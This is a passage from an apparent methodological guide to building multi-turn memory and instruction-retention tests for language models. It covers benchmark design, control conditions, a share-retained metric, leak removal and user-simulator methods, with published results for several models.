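A *PairPref*-style version would add a second conversation with the same rule and request for a summary, but just before turn 4 the developer mentions having switched to a browser that displays equations properly, so the equation would now be fine. A model that avoids the equation in the first conversation and includes it in the second has understood the rule. A model that avoids it in both may have remembered the rule's wording but missed its purpose, although an answer in plain words would do the user little harm.

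### Plans that hide the answer

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter way to keep the simulator from giving the answer away. It studies a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to put agreeing with a user ahead of the facts, by testing whether an assistant uses a remembered preference when it should and ignores it when it shouldn't. For example, a user's taste for short texts should not make the assistant cut required details from a report for the user's team.

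They start with a "schema", which sets out the task's goal, the possible answers, the information needed and the part the remembered preference should play. From this they write the preference, then the final question, and only then plan the conversation. They argue that starting with the dialogue would make it hard to ensure that the preference, the question and the right and wrong answers fit together. CoReflect's example may have gone wrong in this way, by starting with a plausible lesson and then putting a poorly matched preference inside it.

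The dialogue plan gives each turn a function, such as introducing the topic, clarifying requirements, expressing the preference or discussing practical constraints. Two simulators then write the conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant. The user simulator gets only the user's information for the current turn. The assistant simulator gets the conversation so far and whatever it needs for its next reply. Neither gets the target answer, the wrong answer that relying too much on memory would produce, or the name of the task.

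After about ten turns, the researchers add the final question, which contains no hint such as "ignore memory". They then discard dialogues that reveal the answer or contain contradictions, mechanically repeated phrases or unfilled template fields.

The order of the turns depends on the task. If the user changes their mind, the old preference appears in an earlier turn than the new one. If the task tests scope, the preference first appears in a setting where it applies, and a later turn changes the person, audience or constraints.

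The tested model writes only the final answer, since another model has already written the assistant's earlier replies. The test therefore can't show whether the tested model's own long or mistaken replies would have made it lose track of the preference.

An evaluator can have the main benefit without this drawback by running the conversation live and giving the simulator one turn's intent at a time. CoReflect's simulator knows from the start that turn 4 is about the equation. A simulator that receives only "Ask for a summary", and only when turn 4 arrives, has much less to give away. (It can still read the user's earlier messages, so the risk doesn't disappear.)

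### Speech acts and personas

In CoReflect the planner can put anything in the intent field, so one template might have "Challenge for Deeper Detail" and another "Push for More Precision". That makes it hard to compare results by type of turn. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *CMT-Eval*, a Chinese-language benchmark from Beijing Normal University, use a fixed list of six instead. They base it on speech act theory, a branch of linguistics that treats utterances as actions:

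- *follow-up*, asking for more detail about a reply
- *suggestion*, asking for a specific improvement
- *feedback*, giving an opinion or reaction
- *supplementation*, adding information to an earlier request
- *modification*, correcting or changing an earlier request
- *topic shift*, starting a new subject or returning to an old one

Each template is a structured record with an opening question, a persona, a number of turns (usually six to eight) and one of four patterns. The pattern fixes the speech acts at certain turns. The rest are random, except that topic shifts occur only in the pattern dedicated to them. In the "feedback handling" pattern, for example, the user gives feedback in turn 2, makes a suggestion about halfway through, gives feedback again two turns before the end and finishes with another suggestion.

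The eight personas affect how the user writes. Mr. Qi, a company employee, is blunt, uses dialect and makes frequent typing errors. All six tested models scored lowest on average with him.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' messages in advance, and people reviewed them. The tested models then wrote their own replies, one turn at a time. This approach falls between those of the other two benchmarks, and it requires every message to make sense after any reply the model might give.

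| | CoReflect | MemSyco-Bench | CMT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a turn | Free text | A function in a dialogue plan | One of six speech acts |
| User's messages | Written live | Written in advance | Written in advance |
| Information for the writer of those messages | Persona, scenario, whole template | Only what the current turn needs | Persona, opening question, all speech acts |
| Replies before the last turn | Tested model | Separate simulator | Tested model |

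Speech acts make useful filler for a memory test, but an evaluator can't choose them entirely at random. *Modification* is the risky one because it can change the instruction being tested. In one CMT-Eval conversation, a teacher asks for a fable of at most 800 characters that continues Maupassant's story "The Necklace". She wants a moral about honesty, then one about effort and hope, and finally one about being content with what you have. The length limit would make a fair target instruction because she never changes it, but the moral would not because she changes it twice. A template should therefore forbid any modification that changes the target.

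*Topic shift* is a natural way to put distance between the target instruction and the recall turn, since people do change the subject and come back. In CMT-Eval, a detour lasts two or three turns. Topic shift was also the speech act on which models scored lowest, with averages of 3.99 out of 5 for the switch to a new subject and 4.43 for the return, though the tested models date from 2024 and the judge could see the speech act labels. The recall turn itself therefore shouldn't change the subject, because a poor answer there might have nothing to do with memory.

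In CMT-Eval's harder conversations, the user sets a lasting rule in the opening message and may ask for a synthesis of the whole conversation at the end. One user, a middle-school student called Duoduo, wants an article on climate change of no more than 800 characters. GPT-4o wrote about 1,400 and stayed over the limit throughout. Tian and colleagues suggest the model may have trouble counting Chinese characters. The case is not evidence of forgetting, because the model broke the limit from the start. A check on the first reply would have caught this.

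### How many turns to script

CoReflect's planner sets the conversation length to suit each task, but the averages range only from 6.48 turns for operational scenarios to 7.23 for interactive ones. *StructFlowBench* has about four turns per conversation, while each simulated user in *HorizonBench* has a history of about 4,300 turns over six months.

Longer conversations are generally harder. In CoReflect, every model's scores fell as conversations got longer, more for completing the task than for adapting to the user. Some of this decline may be due to differences in the tasks, because the planner gives more turns to tasks that need them. *TurnWise* (2026) also reports a decline over successive turns. A strong model writes the intermediate replies in that study, so a tested model's own earlier mistakes can't be the cause.

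Models can become less reliable even in very short conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports experiments in which users revealed the requirements of a task gradually. Two versions of GPT-4o became much less reliable when the information came in two messages instead of one, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. These are older models, and assembling a task from pieces is not the same as remembering a preference, but the result is still a reason to include a short version of every test.

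The best way to measure the effect of conversation length is to write one template in several lengths. The evaluator keeps the target instruction and the recall turn the same and varies the number of filler turns between them, for example two, six and fourteen. Any drop in recall then comes from the extra turns and not from a different task.

Conversations can also have no fixed length. *Beyond Single-Turn* describes a benchmark, EvolIF, that keeps each conversation going until the simulated user runs out of patience. That may be closer to real use, but it brings back the problem of users who leave before the recall turn.

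### When every conversation has the same order

If every template puts the target instruction in turn 1 and the recall turn in turn 4, the results apply only to that layout. They may also overstate how well the model remembers instructions, because an instruction in the first turn may be the easiest to retain. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and tended to lose what came between.

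Moving both turns later doesn't solve this if they always move to the same place. *GraphIF* (2025) uses 32 conversations of 24 turns, in which the user sets lasting rules in turns 5 and 17 and asks for summaries in turns 13 and 24. Because all the conversations share this layout, the effect of a rule's position still can't be separated from the effect of its distance from the test. The summary in turn 13 covers turns 1 to 12, so it could also repeat the first rule and remind the model of it.

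Three layouts of a six-turn template are enough to separate the two effects:

| Layout | Target instruction | Recall turn | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | 3 |
| B | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | 5 |
| C | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | 3 |

A and B both give the instruction in the opening message but differ in distance. C has the same distance as A but gives the instruction later. With more templates, the evaluator could let a program choose the positions. *HorizonBench*'s generator first writes an outline that sets the preferences, their order and the places for recall turns. It can test a preference once the user has gone 30 days without expressing it, and it is more likely to pick preferences with longer gaps. Within a single chat, the same rule could count turns instead of days.

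The order of the filler turns can matter too. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reordering the turns of artificial dialogues changed between 8.5% and 18.5% of two models' answers, though only as a secondary result. However, shuffling every turn at random can cause other problems. The experiments on getting lost revealed the pieces of each task in random order, and *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that this can produce nonsense, such as a user who changes a variable before defining it. A model may then fail because the conversation is confusing. In the photosynthesis lesson, for example, the developer's challenge to an explanation has to come after the model has given it.

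A compromise is to rotate only the turns that make sense in any order. *StochasT* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions about images, uses a *balanced Latin square* for this. With four filler questions, A to D, the four orders are:

- A, B, C, D
- B, D, A, C
- C, A, D, B
- D, C, B, A

Across the versions, each question appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Layout B, for example, has four turns between the target instruction and the recall turn. The questions in those turns could be why leaves are green, what limits the rate of photosynthesis, where the oxygen comes from and what RuBisCO does. Each comes just before the recall turn in one of the four versions, so no single question can distort the result every time.

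## Designing the turn that tests recall

After writing the other turns, the evaluator writes the message that tests recall. Its wording determines which kind of remembering the test measures. The pass rate means little until the evaluator has also run the same conversation with the target instruction deleted or moved.

### Three kinds of recall turn

Each of the three kinds of remembering (recalling a fact, applying a preference and following a standing instruction) has its own kind of recall turn.

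| Kind | Recall turn | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Does my girlfriend have nut allergies?" | Find the remark |
| Dependent request | "Give me some dessert recipes." | Notice that the remark matters, then apply it |
| Request under a standing instruction | "Recommend some historical films." | Keep applying a rule from the start of the conversation |

MultiChallenge rules out direct questions about earlier turns. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues use "inference memory" for requests that depend on something said earlier (113 of 273 conversations) and "instruction retention" for instructions that continue to apply in later turns (69).

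In the full transcript of the nut-allergy case, the user mentions the allergy in the fourth message, after a question about booking a table. Four turns later, the user asks for a surprise dessert and its ingredients. Without the ingredients, a judge couldn't tell whether a suggested cake contained nuts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer included advice to be very clear with the bakery about the allergy, but the tart it suggested contained pistachio paste. The model would probably have passed if the user had asked directly about the allergy.

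In the instruction-retention conversations, the rule is always in the first message, the user makes it binding for the whole conversation, and no later message contradicts it. In the film-festival case, where the limit is on films rated 15 or 18, Llama 3.1 405B recommended *Gladiator* with a note giving its UK rating as 12, but Sirdeshmukh and colleagues give it as 15. The note suggests that the model retained the rule but was wrong about the film's rating. To measure memory alone, an evaluator needs a rule that requires no outside knowledge, such as "never suggest more than three films".

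The choice of recall turn can change a study's conclusion. *MemUse* (2026) compares seven ways of giving a model access to a user's past conversations, with 40 users and 1,872 sessions. As the model received more of this history, its answers to direct questions improved sharply, but its ordinary replies drew on the history no more often. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have reported a large improvement that users were unlikely to notice.

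The gap is even wider for products that search a memory store before answering. *Madeleine* (2026) reports that an untrained search model had the needed memory among its top ten results for 96.8% of direct questions but only 5.6% of indirect ones. Training raised the figure for indirect questions to 27.7%.

Direct questions are still useful as a second test of the same remark. *Keep It InMind* (2026) uses a direct and an indirect question for each of its 125 tasks. For the indirect question, it also checks whether the fact was in the model's input, because a memory search that finds the fact for one question may miss it for the other. If the fact was in the input and the model still fails, the model didn't apply it. In a single chat that fits in the context window, the fact is in the input for both questions. The evaluator should ask the two questions in separate copies of the conversation,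 since the direct question would remind the model of the fact.

### How PrefEval builds a recall turn

A dependent request works best when a model that ignores what the user said earlier is likely to get it wrong. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built PrefEval, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, on this principle. Each case pairs a query with a preference that a generic answer would probably violate. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to see in New Orleans.

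The researchers started with about 10,000 pairs, each a preference and a query, written by Claude 3 Sonnet on everyday topics such as travel, diet and shopping. Human labellers and language models then discarded pairs whose query contradicted the preference, already asked for what the user preferred, or left out necessary information, such as the city. Five models also answered the queries without seeing the preferences, and pairs whose answers violated the preference more often got priority. The researchers then hand-picked 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 remaining pairs, about 50 for each of 20 topics.

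Each preference comes in three forms. A user with severe gluten intolerance, for instance, can reveal it in these ways:

- *Explicit*: the user states in one sentence that they avoid restaurants serving food with gluten.
- *Choice-based*: the user asks for lunch options, picks the salad bar and turns down the sandwiches, pasta and burgers.
- *Persona-driven*: a school librarian spends four to eight turns planning reading events and mentions a gluten-free snack in passing.

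The persona-driven form is about something else because a long conversation about gluten would keep repeating the preference and make the test easier.

Some of the choice-based dialogues state the user's preference more directly than the name suggests. In one, a user with a peanut allergy says they would rather avoid anything with peanuts. The assistant's closing reply also should not restate the preference, but in the gluten dialogue it calls the salad bar "a great gluten-free choice".

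The distinction between explicit and implicit statements matters for newer models too. *CUE-Mem* (2026) tests memory systems on conversations that include images. With GPT-5.4-mini, the systems scored 31.9 points lower on average at recalling people and things when the evidence was implicit, and 19.3 points lower at making personal recommendations. People who read the full histories scored about the same on both kinds (83.2 and 82.8), so the implicit cues were clear enough to use. Having a few people read any test with an implicit target is worthwhile, because if they can't infer the preference, the model's failure is weak evidence about its memory.

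Zhao and colleagues insert up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated turns between the preference and the query. These turns come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models.

### Distance and the turns in between

Evaluators should record the distance in both turns and tokens, because a turn can be almost any length. Ten of PrefEval's inserted turns come to about 3,000 tokens. Four CoReflect turns, at the average length Li and colleagues report, are longer than that.

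There is no standard distance between an instruction and the turn that tests it. MultiChallenge's conversations have at most ten turns, and its scores show no visible trend with the number of turns. PrefEval's longest conversations have 300 turns, and accuracy falls as the distance grows. An evaluator testing a particular product can base the distances on the product's real conversations. If most users leave after eight turns, a score at 300 turns does not measure recall in a typical conversation.

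The turns between the original instruction and the recall turn can be on the same subject as the recall turn or a different one. *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether models act on an earlier constraint when a later message makes it relevant, uses unrelated subjects. This keeps the intervening turns from revealing or cancelling the constraint. Unrelated turns are safer for measuring how distance affects recall, but a conversation that jumps between different strangers' questions doesn't resemble most people's chats.

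Related filler is more natural, but it can also confuse the model. One MultiChallenge plan has a travel blogger ask for a reminder to write about a favourite restaurant that has closed. The blogger then brings up a second, deliberately similar restaurant, and later asks for a change to the reminder without repeating any of the details. A model that mixes up the two restaurants may have kept both sets of details, so this is a different failure from losing the first set.

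An evaluator can separate the two effects by running the same recall turn after each kind of filler. *PersistBench* (2026), which studies when models should not use stored memories, has a comparable design. In one version, the earlier turns share the broad topic of the final question, and in the other, they start from a random, unrelated request.

### Instructions the user changes or withdraws

Users often change their minds, but instruction-retention tests leave this out, so a model that never updates would look perfect on them. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), which uses TriggerBench's conversations, therefore distinguishes two conditions in which the model should not act on the constraint. In the "null" condition, the user never states it. In the "negative" condition, the user states it, but it has since been resolved or doesn't apply.

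The pharmacist from the earlier example asks for every timetable in reverse order. In a second version of the conversation, she withdraws that instruction a few turns later by saying, "Forget the backwards order, start with the morning from now on." The recall turn is the same in both versions, and a judge can tell from the first line of the timetable which instruction the model followed.

| Model's behaviour | Rule still stands | Rule withdrawn |
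|---|---|---|
| Loses both messages | Fail | Pass |
| Follows the first message only | Pass | Fail |
| Keeps track of the change | Pass | Pass |

The version in which the user withdraws the instruction can't test recall on its own, because a model that has forgotten everything will write an ordinary timetable and pass. The evaluator should count how often the model passes both this version and the one in which the instruction still applies.

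Some requests can't test whether the model noticed a change. If the girlfriend outgrew her nut allergy, a model that missed this might suggest a dessert without nuts, which would still be a good answer.

A preference can also stop mattering even though the user hasn't withdrawn it, for example when they are buying for somebody else. Models often miss this. *PairPref* reports that models kept applying a preference where it didn't fit, even with fewer stored memories or a stricter prompt.

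Mentioning a subject twice may help the model remember it. Zhao and colleagues found that three of four models followed a preference better when an earlier preference contradicted it than when the earlier one was unrelated. A test of changed instructions therefore needs a comparison in which the user mentions the subject just as often but doesn't change the instruction.

### Control conditions

Three controls make the pass rate on the recall turn interpretable. For the nut allergy, they look like this:

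| Condition | Where the allergy appears | What the pass rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Turn 4 of 8 | Performance at a distance of four turns |
| No target instruction | Nowhere | How often the model passes by luck or habit |
| Adjacent instruction | Turn 7, just before the recall turn | Performance with almost no distance |
| Single turn | In the same message as the request, with no earlier conversation | Whether the model can do the task at all |

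In the control without the instruction, the evaluator should remove the allergy and every later mention of it, including the assistant's, and keep everything else. *RealCompanion* (2026) tests models on real long-term conversations and finds that supplying earlier messages improves the answers, but mostly on items that need no memory. If the control had an empty history, the evaluator would wrongly attribute that improvement to memory.

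The pass rate without the instruction can be high. On the MemPABench test of personal assistants, Li, Chen and colleagues found that an assistant with no memory chose the right answer to 40.3% of the final questions about how the user wanted it to act.

For the adjacent control, moving the instruction is better than deleting the turns in between, because the conversation stays the same length and only the instruction's position changes. If the model does much worse in this control than in the single-turn one, the rest of the conversation may be distracting it. The difference can't be due to distance, since the instruction comes right before the request.

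*TriggerBench* filters its cases with similar checks before testing. A leading model must solve each case when given the constraint and the final message without filler, and the final message alone must not produce the right behaviour. The evaluator still needs to run the full conversation without the instruction, because the filler might prompt the right behaviour even if the final message doesn't.

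### The share retained

Suppose a model follows a target instruction in 80% of conversations when the recall turn comes three turns later. All the figures in this example are invented. Without the instruction the model passes 20% of the time, and with the instruction immediately before the recall turn it passes 95%. The share of the instruction's effect that survives the distance is:

share retained = (distant − none) / (adjacent − none)

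= (80 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 60 / 75 = 0.80

The instruction raises the pass rate by 75 points when the test turn comes soon after it. When the test turn comes three turns later, the increase is 60 points, so four fifths of the effect remain.

The same formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Let *m* be the probability that the model uses the instruction at a distance. When it does, it passes 95% of the time, as in the adjacent control. When it doesn't, it passes 20% of the time, as if the user had never given the instruction. Then:

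0.80 = 0.95*m* + 0.20(1 − *m*)

which gives *m* = 0.80. That the raw pass rate is also 80% is a coincidence. Two more invented models show how misleading the raw rate can be:

| | No instruction | Adjacent | Three turns earlier | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 95% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Model B | 60% | 95% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Model C | 20% | 82% | 80% | 0.97 |

All three models would score 80% on a leaderboard. Model B often does the right thing even without the instruction, and the instruction loses almost half its effect over three turns. With Model C, the instruction loses almost none of its effect, but the model has trouble following it even right after receiving it, so improving its memory would do little to raise its score.

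The formula becomes unreliable when the two controls have similar pass rates, and it divides by zero when the rates are equal. If a model passes 90% of the time without the instruction, 95% with it adjacent and 93% with it at a distance, the share is 3/5, or 0.60. Two more passes in every hundred conversations at a distance would raise the share to 1.00, and two fewer would lower it to 0.20. With 100 conversations, chance alone typically moves a pass rate of 93% by two or three points. Choosing a target instruction that has a larger effect on the pass rate reduces this problem.

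The share can also fall below 0 or above 1. Such values may be noise, but they can also have a real cause. A model that follows a formatting rule in every reply builds up examples to copy, so it might follow the rule better later in the conversation than right after the instruction. The assumption about guessing also fails if a model remembers only part of the instruction. A model that recalls an allergy but not which one might avoid milk and serve almonds, which differs from how it would behave if the user had never mentioned an allergy. Evaluators should therefore always publish the three pass rates next to the share.

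*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses a comparable ratio for a different question. It compares conversations in which the user gradually opens up until turn 7 and then returns to shallow topics with conversations that stay shallow throughout. Across the 38 combinations of benchmark, model and measure in which the researchers detected a difference at turn 7, the median ratio four turns later was 0.58.

Restricting the ratio to clear initial effects avoids dividing by numbers close to zero, but it creates a bias because some of those effects will have looked large only by chance. They will shrink on a second measurement regardless of what the model remembers. The researchers dealt with this by identifying the effects in one group and measuring their decline in another. An evaluator can do the same by choosing target instructions on one half of the conversations and calculating the ratio on the other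 half.

### Single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same task

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of three tasks, using nine models and about 100 conversations for each version:

- *Instruction following*: the user limits every answer to five sentences and finally asks something that invites a long answer, such as the whole rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire.
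- *Tool selection*: the model picks the right tool for a request from six, including weather, news and recipes.
- *Entity extraction*: the model extracts the date, time and number of people for a restaurant booking.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the single-turn version and then for the multi-turn version. The averages are simple means across the nine models.

| Model | Instruction following | Tool selection | Entity extraction |
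|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84 → 32 | 100 → 58 | 97 → 83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
| Ministral-8B | 27 → 11 | 99 → 37 | 100 → 88 |
| Mistral-small-24B | 58 → 20 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 89 |
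| Average | 80.1 → 39.2 | 99.9 → 76.6 | 98.1 → 86.1 |

These are older or smaller models, so the levels say little about the best current ones. The differences between tasks are more informative.

Instruction following is the only task that tests a standing instruction, and it shows the largest drop. Tool selection doesn't require the model to remember anything, because the final message clearly calls for one tool, but earlier requests can still distract the model and cause errors. Entity extraction requires earlier turns, because the user scatters the details across them and may correct them. Models got all three details right in 85% of the conversations where the user changed their mind, compared with 91% where the user also mentioned other people's bookings.

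GPT-5 wrote the two versions in each pair from separate prompts, so the final question may differ between them, and part of any drop could come from a harder question. The pooled accuracies that Myung reports with the significance tests also differ from the averages above for two tasks (76.4% for single-turn instruction following and 92.4% for multi-turn entity extraction). Both sets of figures show a large drop in instruction following.

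Myung also writes that instruction-following accuracy reached 96% at ten turns, but that figure comes from the tool-selection results. The instruction-following results have no entry for ten turns. Accuracy in those results was 40% at five turns, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven, so it did not decline steadily.

The study didn't test the models without the instruction, so the share retained can't be calculated properly. The final questions invite long answers, and few models would keep to five sentences unprompted. If neither model ever did, and the single-turn score replaces the adjacent one, GPT-4o retained 63/96, or 0.66, and Ministral-8B retained 11/27, or 0.41. If both models passed 10% of the time without the instruction, GPT-4o's share would fall to 0.62 and Ministral-8B's to 0.06. Ministral-8B follows the instruction so rarely in a single turn that the test can't measure how much it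 forgets.

### Leaks and how to remove them

The control without the instruction catches only leaks that remain when the instruction is removed, so it misses any repetition that the evaluator deletes along with the instruction. Apart from a user simulator that is given too much information, there are five common leaks.

| Leak | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The recall turn contains a reminder | Zhao and colleagues test a prompt that asks the model to "take into account our earlier discussion" | Use reminders only in a separate condition |
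| The assistant repeats the instruction | In the nut-allergy transcript, the next reply has a paragraph headed "Nut Allergy" | Edit the reply if the history is prewritten; otherwise count the distance from the last repetition |
| Earlier replies provide a pattern to copy | GPT-5 had to keep all the assistant's replies in Myung's instruction-following conversations to five sentences | Add a control that keeps the short replies but removes the rule |
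| A later user message hints at the rule | The festival organiser calls the first films "appropriate", a word from the original rule | Fix the wording of any turn that touches on the subject |
| The scenario implies the rule | A festival for children calls for mild films anyway | Choose a rule that the scenario doesn't suggest |

The leak in Myung's conversations probably inflates the results. The models often wrote long replies even though the conversations already contained several short ones.

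Wording shared between the recall turn and the earlier message is harder to spot. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for asking about facts in terms close to the original statement. In its example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to minimise distractions. A recall turn that asked how to avoid distractions would point back to that remark, while a question about which new series to watch would not. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* measures this kind of overlap in TriggerBench with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The constraint was the earlier message most similar to the final one in 71% of the cases about logical consistency, but in only 13% of the cases about keeping track of a changing situation.

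An evaluator can reword a recall turn to reduce the overlap, but should not keep rewording until the system fails. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) did something like this in a pilot, revising five conversations against the similarity program it was testing, and concluded that the revisions had made them artificially difficult. It then wrote 48 more without consulting the program, measured them once and kept them all, including the easy ones.

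The target instruction may also stand out from its surroundings. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) warns that models can exploit detectable patterns in synthetic conversations without remembering anything. For example, a polished sentence about gluten, written by Claude and placed among other people's questions about code, might be easy to find just because it stands out. Having the same simulator write all the user's messages reduces this risk, as does adding a few similar preferences that never become relevant. Extra preferences can themselves improve adherence, so every condition needs the same number of them.

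A second language model can check for remaining leaks. The evaluator deletes the target instruction from a finished conversation, keeps everything after it, including the recall turn, and asks the second model what the user had requested earlier. If the model can often name the instruction, the later turns reveal it. The evaluator can then ask the model to quote the passage that helped, to find out which turn to rewrite.

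## Running the conversation with a simulated user

The tested model may receive a prewritten conversation and write only the last reply, or it may talk to a user simulator that makes up each message as it goes. Giving the user's side more freedom makes the conversation more realistic, but makes it harder to give every model the same test.

### Four ways to play the user

| Method | What the evaluator controls | What is realistic | How it can distort recall |
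|---|---|---|---|
| Finished transcript | Every word before the tested reply | Only the last reply | The model inherits another writer's replies, which may break or repeat the instruction |
| Fixed user lines, live replies | Every user message | The model's own replies, with their mistakes | The user can't react, so a message may not fit the reply before it |
| Simulator with turn intents | The order and purpose of the user's messages | User and model respond to each other | The simulator may repeat the instruction or miss a turn's purpose |
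| Simulator with only a persona and facts | Who the user is and what they know | The whole course of the conversation | The user may never state the instruction, or may leave before it matters |

Using a *finished transcript* takes the least computation because each test needs only one new reply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses one such test, WildBench, which has 1,024 conversations between people and chatbots. The model receives the conversation through the user's last message and writes the next reply. Because the transcript is fixed, the distance between the instruction and the reply is the same for every model, and an evaluator can search the history for leaks before testing any model.

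The drawback is that the model being tested didn't write the earlier replies. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tests how much this matters when a model plays a fictional character. The researchers took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds, kept the user's messages and the plot, and wrote a better and a worse version of the character's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models continued from the better replies, but below it when they continued from the worse ones.

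In a memory test, the borrowed replies also give the tested model examples to imitate. In the revised photosynthesis lesson, the developer asks in turn 1 for no chemical equations and in turn 4 for a summary. If the borrowed replies in turns 2 and 3 contain equations, the conversation already shows the rule being broken without the user objecting. An equation in turn 4 may then result from imitation rather than forgetting.

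With *fixed user lines*, the evaluator writes the user's turns in advance, and each model builds on its own replies. CMT-Eval, the Chinese-language benchmark described earlier, works this way. The script prevents the user from leaking anything the evaluator didn't write, but also from reacting to the model. If the model ends turn 2 by asking how much chemistry the developer knows, the question goes unanswered because turn 3 is already written.

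Fixed user messages can also help show whether a model's own earlier replies caused its later errors. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes completed conversations between a model and a simulator and replays them with the same user messages but altered model replies, in some experiments changing one turn at a time. Any change in the final answer must come from the altered replies. The comparison doesn't capture how the user might have responded differently to them.

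A *simulator with turn intents*, as in CoReflect, can answer the model's questions while keeping to the planned order. It can also stray from the plan. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, a benchmark of how well models keep up with changing requirements, found that a free-running simulator could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. They therefore split each user turn into three steps:

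1. A language model reads the latest reply and notes what it asked, which requirements it met or broke, and what information is missing.
2. A fixed set of rules chooses the user's next move, such as correcting the model, supplying information or closing the topic.
3. A language model puts that move into words that suit the persona.

This makes the user's decisions easy to inspect, but a memory test needs different rules. Suppose the model breaks the target instruction by writing an equation in turn 2. A real developer might well complain, and so would a simulator that corrects mistakes, but the complaint would repeat the instruction. The evaluator can either forbid such complaints and accept an unusually patient user, or allow them and measure distance from the latest complaint.

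A *simulator with only a persona and facts* generates its own messages instead of sending them from a list. In PersonaChatBench, the simulated user may state a need at once, explain it over several turns, or leave without mentioning it. Deng and colleagues check separately whether the simulator kept to its persona and its facts. This method is the closest to ordinary use, but it is the hardest to use for comparing recall because the distance between an instruction and the turn that tests it varies across conversations, and each model faces a different set of recall turns.

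The revised photosynthesis template uses fixed wording for turns 1 and 4 and intents for the rest. This mix is probably the best compromise for most memory tests.

### Live and pre-written histories compared

*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies. Its 20 simulated users have personal details, such as level of experience, that change over 11 periods. Each session opens with a fixed line that reveals some of these details, and GPT-4.1 then improvises the rest of the user's messages. After each period, the assistant answers ten multiple-choice questions about what would suit the user now.

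The researchers then repeated the test, giving every assistant the conversations GPT-4.1 had held with the users instead of having it talk to them itself. The memory score is similar to the share retained in the previous section. Random guessing scores 0, and an assistant that performs as well as it would if given the user's current details scores 1.

| Model | Live history | Pre-written history |
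|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.327 | 0.317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.269 | 0.204 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.164 |

For six of these eight older models, the two scores differ by 0.015 or less. GPT-4.1's match is expected, since the pre-written conversations were its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the main exception, falling from third place to fifth.

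The choice between live and pre-written histories mattered more for products that add a memory store to a model. Cheng and colleagues compared ten memory set-ups, all built on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that came first with live histories came fourth with pre-written ones. They think this is because what such a system stores depends closely on how it converses. Evaluators should therefore run the conversations live when comparing memory products, though they can often save money by using a shared history when comparing plain models.

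Live replies also change the distance between an instruction and the point where it is tested. AMemGym's live histories averaged between 60,000 and 140,000 tokens, depending on the model. The users' messages are short, so most of the difference must come from the length of the replies. A model that writes longer replies therefore faces a harder test. That is fair if the test is meant to measure how well a product remembers in use, but not if it is meant to measure how well the model remembers over a given number of tokens.

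*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) also found that scripted and live conversations gave similar scores. Only 4 of 12 comparisons differed significantly, all in favour of live conversation, and the study concludes that a replayed transcript captures most of the same information at a fraction of the cost. But seeing earlier turns improved the translations only modestly, so this result may not hold for tests in which the earlier turns are essential.

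### One step of the simulator

The pseudocode below produces one user message for a template that mixes fixed messages and intents.

```
INPUTS
  persona      how the user talks, without the target instruction
  intent       the purpose of this turn only
  fixed_text   the exact message, if the template gives one
  history      the conversation so far
  target       the target instruction, for the leak check only

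if there is a fixed_text:
    send fixed_text and stop

feedback = empty
repeat up to 4 times:
    draft = simulator(persona, intent, history, feedback)

    if leak_check(draft, target) finds a leak:
        feedback = "Leave out: " + the leaking words
    else if intent_check(draft, intent) fails:
        feedback = "The message must do this: " + intent
    else:
        send draft and stop

mark the conversation as invalid
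```

Suppose the intent for turn 2 of the photosynthesis lesson is "Ask where ATP and NADPH come from". The simulator's first draft is "Good, no equations. Where does the ATP come from?" The leak check rejects it. The second draft, "Fine. Go on.", passes that check but fails the second one because it doesn't ask the question. The third, "Where do the ATP and NADPH actually come from?", passes both checks and goes to the tested model. The rejected drafts stay out of the history.

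A search for words such as "equation" and "formula" catches the obvious leaks. It would miss "keep it in plain words like before", so the leak check also needs a language model to recognise paraphrases. The check applies only to messages between the target instruction and the recall turn, since later messages can't affect the result.

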